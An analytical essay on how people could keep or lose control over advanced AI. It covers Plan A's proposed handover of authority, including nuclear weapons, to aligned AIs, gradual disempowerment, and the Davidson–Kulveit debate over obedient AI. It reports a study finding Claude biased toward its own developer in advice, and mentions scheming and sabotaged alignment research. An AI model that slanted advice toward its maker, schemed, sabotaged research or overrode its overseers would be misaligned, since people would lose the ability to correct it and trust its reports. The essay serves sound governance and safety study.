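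The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that yelling is not a procedure, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar shows whether missiles are in the air, while a warning about AI might come from a panel of experts known for disagreeing. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly accept a better proposal. He also thought that open research and the mutual threat to data centres would improve on the present, even if governments had to muddle through each dispute.

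Despite its faults, the phone call is one of the clearest examples of a decisive choice in the project's two scenarios. Experts on both sides have argued the question in public, the leaders' bargain changes what companies may build, and the leaders can lift the ban a year later. Fixed rules might well lead to wiser decisions, but they would leave less for the leaders to decide.

### Good choices by assumption

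*Introducing Plan A* states that in its story America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when that benefits them. The American president is therefore wise by assumption. This is a fair way to write a recommendation, since a plan has to describe what happens if people follow it, but the story is not evidence that a president would follow it.

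A reader of the project's announcement doubted that a deal was politically realistic. He wrote that presidential candidates treat AI and China as separate subjects, and that a deal would make sense to them only if they first accepted the idea of a race to superintelligence. He thought a government that did accept it would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands.

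Later in the story, AI forecasters help create the political will. Voters, politicians and journalists consult various AI advisers with good forecasting records. The authors hope these advisers can show convincingly which policies will go well and which will lead to mass poverty or worse. Such systems have started to appear. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a start-up founder's AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events.

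It is less clear whether leaders who depend on such forecasters still judge for themselves. Winning bets shows skill at questions whose answers soon become known. A president deciding whether to extend the pause needs to know what would happen under each choice, and nobody can check the forecast for the choice not made. Trusting a forecaster with an excellent record may still be sensible, but it passes the test of own judgement only if the president could tell when the forecaster had left something out.

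Kokotajlo gives an example of how hard that can be to notice. Researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's AI, to advise people choosing between a job they cared about and a better-paid one. Claude recommended the better-paid job more often when that job was at Anthropic than when it was at OpenAI, and found papers that supported the recommendation. The effect wasn't huge, and someone asking for advice once could hardly have detected it. Kokotajlo thinks a bias like this could affect an election if it were repeated across millions of conversations.

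The proposed remedy is openness about how companies train their AIs, together with many competing suppliers. A commenter replied that giving everyone their own AI to resist persuasion only moves the problem to the AIs, which will then try to persuade each other. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* suggests having many institutions with the technical skill to check AI methods and with different political loyalties, which seems more useful here. A president who couldn't examine a forecaster could then at least ask people with a motive to find its faults. Without such critics, the forecasters would hold much of the real authority, even if every forecast were honest. Leaders who could consult critics might judge for themselves about as well as they do now when they rely on economists.

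### Choosing to stop deciding

Bayesian Investor, in a largely sympathetic review, describes Plan A's long-term vision as handing control over to AIs. Under the plan, people decide when and on what terms to do this. Plan A therefore does not aim to keep people in charge permanently, though the second view is sometimes taken to mean that.

The paper argues for a handover on the grounds that human control is dangerous too. Once AIs are aligned, the remaining risks are mostly of people doing bad things, such as breaking the deal, launching a nuclear war or staging a coup. If a leader tried to seize power and fire the missiles for no reason, an aligned AI in control of the missiles would refuse. One commenter asked why the handover had to happen so quickly if everything was going so well by 2038. The paper's answer would presumably be that each extra year is another chance for a secret project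 or a political crisis.

The decision to hand over easily passes the first test, since people could keep pausing instead. Whether it rests on their own judgement depends on the evidence that the AIs are aligned, and AIs will have done most of that research. In the best case, they would replace today's AIs with more mathematical ones and prove that the new ones are aligned, or at least that they accept correction. People could check the proof themselves or with a simple program. They would still have to judge whether the property proved was what they meant by "aligned", but that question would at least be small enough for human experts to debate.

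The handover would probably fail the third test by design. An AI that gave the missiles back whenever a government demanded them would be no use against a coup, so the protection works only if later leaders can't easily undo the handover.

Afterwards, presidents would still run day-to-day policy, and those choices could pass all three tests. But presidents would be running it because the AIs let them, as *Introducing Plan A* more or less puts it. Someone would also have to decide what counts as day-to-day policy. Sending troops to a border can be ordinary policy one year and the start of a nuclear crisis another, and the side that controls the weapons is in a strong position to decide which it is.

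The handover also lets the AIs decide a larger matter, the pace of AI, which governments fought to control for a decade. In the scenario, the AIs begin building superintelligence soon afterward, but *Introducing Plan A* would let them wait until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure.

The AIs would also need to be good at philosophy, because experiments can't settle some of the questions they would face. AI 2040 proposes a plan for governing space that forbids torture and slavery, and it expects superintelligent AIs to help define both. A commenter objected that the scenario never explains how AIs became good at such questions. An author replied that making them good at philosophy might be very difficult and might not happen by default. He called this a big concern and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. He hoped that many people would spend years working with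 human-level AIs during the pause and make progress on it.

That hope is plausible, but the difficulty is serious for the handover. An AI could be honest, loyal and cautious and still reason badly about what counts as suffering. Tests for deception wouldn't reveal the problem, and neither would a proof that the AI does what its designers intended. People would have to notice poor philosophical reasoning on questions they have disagreed about for centuries.

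### The authors' own odds

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid total catastrophe. Overall, he expects that people will not solve the problems in time.

Kokotajlo still thinks the plan is worth pursuing, because he thinks that under current conditions AIs will more likely than not turn on people. If the probability of catastrophe is above 0.5 without the plan and 0.15 with it, adopting the plan has a leverage of more than 0.35. A president's offer to China has less, because China may refuse. If the offer had an even chance of producing a deal (an invented figure), its leverage would be about half as large. That would still be very large for one diplomatic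 proposal, but only if Kokotajlo's estimates are roughly right, and nobody can test them.

### Talks between America and China in late 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should always keep AI under human control.

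These steps fit the early part of Plan A, when the deal is still two or three years away. Kokotajlo compares the plan to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs were in constant contact although neither side trusted the other, and he doesn't imagine a single grand treaty. A standing dialogue could grow into something similar to that wartime contact. An incident channel would help with a dispute like the one in 2031.

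But a government can warn its rival through talks without being able to check the rival's claims, and Plan A depends entirely on checking. The technology for monitoring data centres would take another year or two to prepare. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures and draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities. Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing America would also slow China, and a president could begin before China agreed.

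The understanding on human control is the weakest of the three developments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this. Without a written commitment, inspectors have nothing to verify. The wording is also very loose, since an officer who approves every target an AI suggests is still involved in the decision. The principle, if taken seriously, would be hard to reconcile with the end of Plan A, where an AI has the final say over nuclear weapons and can refuse a president's order to launch.

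## Third view: people lose influence gradually, with no deciding moment

The first two views each depend on a decision that someone makes at a known time. A committee votes, a president offers a deal, or governments hand over their missiles. On the third view, people could lose their influence without any such decision, through a great many small choices, most of them sensible, to let AI do what a person used to do.

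Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest account of how this could happen. They published it in January 2025, and a version called *Position* (2025) appeared that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The argument has six steps:

1. Markets, governments and other large institutions mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
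2. They do so for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting and shopping, and the institutions need people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences.
3. If AI replaces people in those roles, the need disappears and the deliberate steering weakens too.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
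5. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so a failure in one makes the others more likely to fail.
6. If they all drift far enough from what people want, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and they may never recover.

The argument depends mostly on step three. Votes and purchases, which look like independent sources of power, work partly because governments and businesses need the people who vote and buy. A strike hurts an employer who can't find other workers. A government that ignored an election today would have to worry that its officials, soldiers and taxpayers might not put up with it. If it no longer needed any of them, it could still hold elections, but ignoring the results would be much less risky.

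### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for work has made up about 60 per cent for over a century. People therefore produce much of what the economy makes and buy most of it. Someone in a rich city can reliably get a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer has earned some too.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people with more complicated ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. AI may learn to do that too, which would leave workers without a more complicated job to move into.

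Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why firms would switch quickly from human workers to AI. A company can copy an AI for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for an AI. Students and firms also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which leaves fewer skilled people to hire and makes the switch more necessary. People may get little warning from wages, because in a simplified model that the paper adapts from economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and collapse only later, though still before machines can do everything.

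People without jobs could live on income from shares or state payments. The paper accepts this and calls the result "relative disempowerment", in which people may be richer than today while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. Bales would call this disenfranchisement without incapacitation. In a harsher version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

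Owning shares might not protect people's influence, even if it protects their income. The paper cites Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. The aristocrats lost out to other people, though, so the example shows only that owning the old assets is weak protection when new ones grow much faster.

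### Culture

Some ideas and customs spread because they are useful, as recipes and money are, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. All of them have needed people to pass them on. This limited the damage a harmful ideology could do, because one that ruined its followers tended to lose the people who spread it. If AIs can write, recommend and pass on ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could keep spreading even after the people it harmed are gone.

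The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later AIs. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Human fascination drove much of the spread, so this small example shows only that machines can help a cultural pattern persist.

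Human culture might flourish in this future and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the Indigenous cultures of North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence on the states around them. This loss would also affect the test of own judgement, because people take many of their beliefs and wishes from the culture around them, and AIs would produce most of that culture.

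### The state

Governments have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and run offices. Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, the paper argues that this need helped make states more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who can refuse to obey him.

Rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil, give an idea of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. A government with enough oil money doesn't have to tax its citizens much, so they take less part in politics, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might treat its citizens the same way. It could go further, because an oil state still needs people to staff its police and army, while AI could do much of that work.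 Such a state might also predict and break up protests before they had any effect.

The comparison has limits. Norway was a democracy before it found a great deal of oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive some loss of dependence on citizens. But Norway still taxes its people and needs them to work, so its example doesn't show whether institutions would survive a complete loss of that dependence.

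Elections could continue while people lost influence, and politicians would keep their formal authority. But they would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them, and eventually what the existing law says. An oversight board might need another AI to check the first one's work.

### How one loss speeds up the others

Kulveit and colleagues point out that influence between systems such as the economy and the state can work against people as well as for them, so the state may not rein in the economy, and voters may not rein in the state. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape laws and public attitudes. AI companies with much more money could do the same, and friendlier laws would then make them even richer.

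The obvious remedies can also backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. This makes up for lost wages, but people then rely for their living on a government that no longer depends on them. If the state regulates AI-made culture, it gains power over what citizens hear. Giving voters more direct control over the state makes it more vulnerable to whatever is shaping their opinions. The paper shows that each remedy puts more strain on an institution that AI is already weakening, but not that such remedies usually fail.

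No AI has to seek power for any of this to happen. Companies push against regulation to protect their profits, governments compete for military advantage, and lonely people want companions. Each AI may do exactly what its user asks. In AI 2027, better evidence of Agent-4's scheming might have saved everyone, but here there may be no scheming to find. (Tom Davidson, whose objections come under the fourth view, doubts that people with obedient AI would let this happen.)

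### Two managers and twenty decisions

Competition turns these temptations into pressure. In an invented example, two firms supply food to schools, and an AI at each firm proposes twenty purchases a week. One firm's manager spends two hours reviewing each purchase, which fills her forty-hour week. The rival's manager reviews only one of the twenty, which takes him two hours. Each manager's time costs £100 an hour. A bad purchase costs the firm £10,000, but a review always catches it.

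Full review costs £200 per purchase. The rival spends an average of £10 per purchase on review, but pays for the bad purchases among the 95 per cent that nobody checks. If a proportion *p* of the AI's proposals are bad, the rival's cost per purchase is

£10 + 0.95 × *p* × £10,000.

| Proposals that are bad | Cost with full review | Cost with one in twenty reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £200 | £485 |
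| 2% | £200 | £200 |
| 1% | £200 | £105 |

While the AI is mediocre, the careful firm has lower costs. Once only 1 per cent of the AI's proposals are bad, the rival saves £95 on every purchase, or £1,900 a week. The careful firm can then accept lower profits, raise its prices or cut the review. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall well behind, possibly until they can't compete at all.

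The careful manager's decisions pass all three tests as long as she keeps her job. The firm doesn't buy if she says no, she has time to check a supplier herself, and she can switch suppliers the following month. But if her decision to keep reviewing everything drives schools to the cheaper rival, most of the industry's purchases will go unreviewed anyway, so she has almost no influence over whether people or AIs choose what schools buy.

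At the rival firm, the manager passes the tests on the one purchase he reads. His decisions on the other nineteen fail the test of own judgement, even if he signs for the whole batch and could refuse it. At first he can go back to reviewing everything. But he has 38 spare hours a week, and if he spends them on more reviews, still reading one purchase in twenty, he can oversee 400 purchases a week. Reviewing all 400 would take 800 hours a week, or twenty full-time managers, and after a few years there may not be twenty people with the training.

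Firms would keep full review for longer where mistakes cost more. If a bad purchase cost £1 million, full review would be worth its cost until fewer than 1 in 5,000 proposals were bad. Competition should therefore reduce human review of routine decisions first. But each firm counts only its own losses, so when a mistake also harms other people, the firm will cut review sooner than they would like.

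A law could require both firms to review everything. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight for critical decisions, but they expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs, the more firms gain by getting round it, and countries without the rule may grow faster. A firm could also obey the letter of the law by giving its manager two minutes per purchase. (How people actually behave when they approve an AI's recommendations comes later.)

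### Why a story of turning points misses this

AI 2027 dates the loss of human control, in hindsight, to the end of December 2027. A gradual loss might have no such date. Suppose a thousand firms and agencies each cut back human review, and each cut lowers the probability that people keep control by 0.0005 (again, an invented figure). No single cut would merit a scene in a story, but if the effects simply add up, together they lower the probability by 0.5, which is more than the leverage of the committee's vote in the earlier example.

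A scenario built on turning points cannot show this kind of loss, because somebody is still visibly deciding at each one. It can show a president making a choice without showing whether the government still depends on taxing wages, or whether soldiers could still refuse an order. A scenario could show the loss by tracking figures from year to year. Kulveit and colleagues propose several such measures, including the shares of GDP that go to human labour and to AI, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much popular culture people still create.

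AI 2040 includes one such figure, for how few Americans still have jobs. Its long pause at the level of top human experts is meant to keep people in charge. But on the third view, gradual disempowerment requires only AI that does most jobs as well as people and more cheaply, so it could continue for years during the pause. Supporters of Plan A could fairly answer that the same years would give governments time to protect people's votes and incomes, but that would make the pause a much larger political project than controlling the AIs and counting chips.

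### The shortage of real cases

A sceptic could fairly complain that the paper names few concrete cases. It cites oil states, tobacco lobbying and a chatbot that behaved badly, but no country whose government stopped listening to its citizens after machines replaced them.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that no society has ever run without human labour and thought, so nobody has seen what happens when institutions stop needing people. They argue that people easily overlook how much that need protects them. Even the most abhorrent regimes relied on people, who therefore kept some influence, and regimes that couldn't support basic human needs eventually collapsed. They add that some of the harms may be hard to recognise in advance.

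This explains why the cases are missing, but it can't replace them. The parts of the argument that researchers can check, such as whether governments listen less when they depend less on taxpayers, support the claim that influence would shrink but are little evidence of how far. The paper lists the point at which human influence becomes "critically compromised" as an open research question. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom the paper quotes, estimates an additional 50 per cent chance that people gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. The historical cases give no way to check his estimate.

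### How 272 experts rated the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of opinions from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. They considered 24 risks, looking five years ahead.

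One of these risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". The definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control. It also covers personal effects, such as feeling disempowered or losing mental abilities, so it is broader than the loss described by Kulveit and colleagues. Of the 272 experts, 127 counted this risk among their areas of expertise.

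The experts did not rank loss of agency among the five most severe risks, which had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. It was also not among the five risks they most often chose as a top concern. At least 21.6 per cent of the experts chose each of those five. But they gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if companies and governments took pragmatic precautions. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

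The experts ranked AI-driven concentration of power in the top five on both lists and rated the race between AI developers and between states among the most severe risks. They were therefore more worried about some of the pressures behind gradual disempowerment than about the loss of agency itself.

These ratings are mild evidence against a disaster of this kind before 2030. They are much weaker evidence against the third view as a whole, which doesn't predict a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues also note that experts may find the severity levels easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social and economic change. One expert chose loss of agency as a top concern because "all the leverage for avoiding the worst case scenarios" might lie in the next five years, but expected people to neglect it. Another put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, or 5 per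 cent with precautions, because cheap measures seldom address gradual disempowerment. The participants were specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other people, and their probabilities are personal judgements rather than observed frequencies.

### Short-sighted policy and permanent loss

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how governments might fail to respond even if the loss of influence takes years. In this scenario, AI systems that select information for attention make dramatic events seem more urgent than slow changes, so governments spend their money on visible crises. Analysts who study slow problems get moved to emergency work or leave. Eventually nobody in government can challenge the AI's recommendations, and the AI goes on applying values that people gave it decades earlier.

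In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as procedures for contesting an AI's decisions, extend this to 25 to 35 years. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from data on real governments. Sahoo also goes too far in calling short-sighted policy the primary mechanism, since competition would put pressure on the two food suppliers even under a far-sighted government. The most useful part of the account is the departure of the analysts, which explains how a government could keep the right to refuse an AI's advice but lose the ability to tell when to do so.

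Sahoo proposes that governments be deliberately inefficient by protecting the budgets for long-term work and reserving some important decisions for human deliberation, even where AI is faster. People lose the skill of deliberation if they don't use it. A country that did this would be in much the same position as the careful manager, paying for review that its rivals had dropped.

Delegation can also be temporary, as when a firm tries an AI for a year and then goes back to human buyers. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to permanent loss into three stages, each of which needs its own evidence. First people transfer important authority to AI, then their ability to influence events erodes, and finally they lose every realistic way of getting it back.

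The rival food supplier has clearly reached the first two stages. It hasn't reached the third, because a government could still require human review and pay to train the reviewers, even if that took ten years. The loss would become permanent only if something kept blocking that fix, most likely a state that no longer needed its citizens and whose automated police could stop them from forcing a change. The case for permanent loss therefore depends much more on whether governments automate their armies and police than on how many purchases a manager reviews.

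## Fourth view: obedient AI keeps people in command

Supporters of the fourth view doubt the third view's claim that people could lose their influence even if every AI did what its user asked. They argue that someone with an obedient and very capable AI could ask it whether anything threatened their position, and then tell it to deal with the threat. They think it would be odd if that person still ended up with no say.

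An obedient AI is one aligned with whoever gives it orders. The view therefore implies only that people who have such an AI stay in command.

### Why owners might stay in charge

People start with a large advantage because they own nearly everything. An AI that does all the work in a factory doesn't become its owner, and the profits still go to the shareholders. The shareholders may not understand what the factory does, but that is already common. In the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, a co-author admitted having very little sense of what their own stocks were doing. A sceptic replied that companies still serve their shareholders fairly well, and that shareholders who wanted to "fill the world with happy lizards" could probably do it.

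Another sceptic expected company boards and governments to ask AI how any reorganisation would affect their own power, and to do something else if it predicted that they would lose all of it. Self-interest would be enough to make them do this, without public spirit or an agreement with their rivals.

An owner could even delegate almost everything. A taxi passenger leaves the driving decisions to the driver but chooses the destination and can change it halfway. Similarly, a person could give an AI a broad aim, let it choose every step, and keep the power to change the aim or replace the AI. The choice of aim could pass all three tests. The steps would fail the test of own judgement, but on this view that does no harm.

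Unlike a taxi passenger, who can see when the car is heading the wrong way, the owner of a thousand companies run by AI might have only the AI's reports to go on. The first sceptic therefore assumed that AIs would not lie blatantly or tamper with measurements, that they would not get strong property rights before people were confident they were aligned, and that no conflict would become so bitter that risking humanity's destruction looked worthwhile. The co-author mostly agreed with these assumptions, but could imagine people losing a great deal of influence without any of them failing completely, and expected the one about AI rights to weaken first.

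### The strategy-stealing assumption

Owners can keep their fortunes and still lose influence if other fortunes grow faster. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a condition under which people would avoid this. He considered a world that contains both people with aligned AI and some unaligned AIs. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a matching strategy to gain about as much influence. This influence is "flexible", so people can use it for whatever they later decide they want. Under this assumption, people who began with 99 per cent of the world's resources would end up with roughly 99 per cent of the influence.

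The name comes from a game theory proof that works for noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a cross anywhere, pretend to be the second player, and follow that strategy. If it called for a square she had already taken, she could play anywhere else. An extra cross never hurts, so she would always win too. The two players can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

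The proof doesn't require anyone to know what a good strategy looks like. People competing with an unaligned AI would have a harder job, since they or their AIs would have to find the matching strategy and carry it out. Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for other arguments, not as an established fact. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who questioned him at length, suggested that it made more sense as something for researchers to try to make true.

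For obedient AI to keep people in command, aligned AI must be about as capable and as cheap as unaligned AI. Researchers call any extra cost of making AI aligned the "alignment tax", and a high tax would put people at a permanent disadvantage. People would also need good defences against engineered diseases, which could kill them but not an AI.

People also have to care enough about the future. In an example of Christiano's, unaligned AI has 1 per cent of the world's resources and spends all of it on gaining influence, while people have 99 per cent and spend a tenth. The AI's share of the spending is then

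1 ÷ (1 + 0.1 × 99) ≈ 0.09,

or about nine times its share of the resources. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, after which people can go on matching the AI's strategy. A commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues applied the same reasoning to people who ignore their AIs' advice. If only one person in a hundred listened, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold, but it wouldn't disappear. That is a very large loss to call acceptable. It also leaves the future to the one person in a hundred, which is hardly what most people would understand by humans staying in command.

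Finally, people must be able to hold influence in proportion to their resources. A group with 1 per cent of the world's wealth can invest it as cleverly as anyone else and keep its 1 per cent. But if a majority vote decides how people use the resources of space, a group with 1 per cent of the votes can't copy the majority's strategy, so it loses.

Dai mainly objected that obedience itself might make people uncompetitive. Human users make mistakes, and an AI that has to respect them will do worse than one that doesn't. For example, users may fail to understand a subtle strategy, and then they can hardly copy it.

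Christiano answered that he wasn't imagining an AI that waits to be told to do things like start a car company. The order would be more like making money and then making sure "that I remain in control of that company and its profits". Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier examples were much narrower, such as scheduling an appointment, and suspected him of relying on narrow orders to argue for safety and broad ones to argue for competitiveness. Christiano replied that he meant what users would want if they thought it through. He noted that users can't tell whether they are in control, so their wish to be in control has to mean more than what they say.

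This answer deals fairly well with competitiveness, since an AI with a broad order can use any strategy its rivals can. But it changes what being in command means, because the AI would judge whether its user was still in control, and the user would have to take its word for it. With a well-aligned AI, the user might get everything they wanted, but they could not judge for themselves whether they still had any power.

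### Income without wages

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is the most direct answer to the third view. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, wrote these rough notes after spending a couple of days on the original gradual disempowerment paper. He thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. Jan Kulveit, the original paper's lead author, replied in the comments.

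Part of their disagreement is about the word "aligned". Kulveit uses it in its ordinary sense, to describe an AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He thinks such AI could still disempower everyone. He would agree with Davidson if "aligned" meant something far more ambitious, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson accepts the ordinary definition and still disagrees with him.

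Davidson first argues that wealth would stay in human hands. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, anyone can make more copies of them, so competition may push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50 per cent and give the revenue to people. Davidson accepts that wealth would become very concentrated, because only a small fraction of people own much capital.

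Kulveit answered that people would find it hard to own a share of everything while technology was transforming the economy. Property and taxes also depend on a state that enforces them. Even income collected in someone's name may not be theirs to use. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in those taxes and could spend the money, but he no longer can.

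Davidson replied that AIs could invest for people much as venture capitalists do, and that property already depends completely on the state. A commenter writing on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Kulveit seems to have the better argument on security, because people without wages would have much less to fall back on if the state stopped protecting them. But the money wouldn't necessarily go to AIs, since another group of people might take it.

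The same commenter noted that, at the time, most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, even with an AI adviser. Davidson concluded that such barriers favour the people who are allowed to invest, at the expense of other people and AIs. That outcome seems more likely than everyone staying rich or everyone becoming poor.

### Who shapes what people want

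Davidson also argues that if people have most of the money, they will keep control of culture. AIs may produce nearly everything that people watch and read, but people will decide what to pay for. Some will fall for addictive or manipulative material, but they will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who are flourishing.

Kulveit objects that this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them. Whoever produces most of the culture can therefore shape the demand for it. He says, for example, that people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power run anonymous accounts that influence American political discussion and even what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson answers that people would own the AIs producing the culture. The commenter on Kulveit's side replies that people also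 own the businesses that produce clickbait, and use those businesses to make money.

Kulveit is right that money doesn't protect anyone from persuasion, but that alone doesn't show that AI-made culture would push people towards giving up power. Another commenter considered the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire despite his hostility to its privileges. The court might have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered the aristocracy, but few writers were that witty. AI could make such wit common. Even if groups that favoured human control paid for only 1 per cent of what AIs wrote, that might be enough to produce material as entertaining as the other side's, and readers could choose the side they liked. This competition would help people who want to keep power, but it would also help anyone selling flattery.

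### Kings and figureheads

Davidson agrees with much of the third view on the state, including that governments may stop serving citizens whose work they no longer need. But he can't see how this would disempower the people at the top, such as Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies. They could get truthful AI and would want it, so they would receive a warning. There are few of them, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish a rival who broke an agreement. At worst, they could sit in bunkers while their AIs competed, then take charge of the resources.

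Kulveit asks why formal power should keep producing real power, and again points to the British monarch. He also doubts that a few dozen people control today's states and large companies. In his view, the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it, and he expects institutions to align their AIs with institutional interests.

He puts this as a dilemma. If the American government's AIs are aligned with the government as a whole, no human may end up with real power, and officials will just approve whatever the AIs do. If the AIs are aligned with the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the AIs' goals, and why an AI aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's official goals, such as protecting its people.

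A commenter's objection weakens the British monarchy as evidence for Kulveit's argument. The commenter pointed out that British kings lost their power openly rather than through a subtle process that nobody noticed. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne. Later kings gave up much of their remaining power after watching revolutions elsewhere. On this reading, the closest AI equivalent would be AIs overthrowing some governments by force and the other governments surrendering peacefully.

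The example therefore doesn't show that a ruler with a loyal army and honest advisers loses power without anyone trying to take it. Kulveit's point about institutions is stronger, because it doesn't depend on a rebellion. If a prime minister told a government AI to ignore the law, it might refuse, just as the civil service might. The prime minister would then command the AI only within limits that other people had set, and no human would be in command if nobody remained who could change those limits.

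A co-author of the paper suggested another route, in which leaders knowingly give up power. A leader might accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their AI do as it pleased with everything they owned. Rivals who cared more about the long term might have to accept similar deals to keep up. Davidson thought these leaders would do better with an AI that represented their interests throughout. He estimates that disempowerment of *all* humans despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

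### Handing over as a way to gain control

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI could be less so. It could also increase people's "effective control of the situation", meaning that events would turn out more as they wanted. He compares human leaders in a world of superintelligence to a ten-year-old making big decisions, and thinks that refusing to hand them to an aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

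Kulveit responds by asking whom the AI is aligned with. A handover that increases the president's effective control may reduce everyone else's, so "our" control can rise only if the AI acts for all of us or if people have a way to settle their disagreements.

Effective control is also different from making decisive choices. A patient who wants to recover is more likely to do so if she lets a good surgeon decide how to operate than if she directs the operation herself. Her one decisive choice is to have the operation. Davidson's argument works well for this kind of delegation, but it applies less to a patient who never wakes up while her surgeon goes on acting in her interests. People in that position might get a wonderful future without deciding any of it.

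### Waiting for the problems to appear

Davidson suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later. He argues that people would understand the problem better as it happened and would have much better AI to help them deal with it. A coup or an AI takeover, by contrast, might leave no time to respond, and powerful opponents would resist any attempt to do so.

Davidson adds that an in-between level of alignment may not last. The third view is most distinctive at this level, where AIs are aligned well enough not to seize power but still fail to represent people's interests. Millions of superintelligent AIs, thinking over a hundred times faster than people, could work on alignment for years while people were losing influence. If the AIs were aligned well enough to make some progress, the next AIs would do better still. If they sabotaged the research, the problem would be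 the more familiar one of power-seeking AIs.

In a related exchange about asking AI for advice, Kulveit imagined how a well-behaved AI might respond to someone who was losing influence. The AI might agree that people were on a path to disempowerment and that only a massive reform of government would help. But it would say that it couldn't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because government-aligned overseers were watching it, and would offer mental health advice instead.

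The joke's serious point is that an AI can be honest and still not help people take power back. Advice can also fail when the person in charge doesn't want it. Another commenter observed that Hugo Chávez, as president of Venezuela, could have consulted the world's best economists about price controls. The commenter doubted that better advisers would have changed the result.

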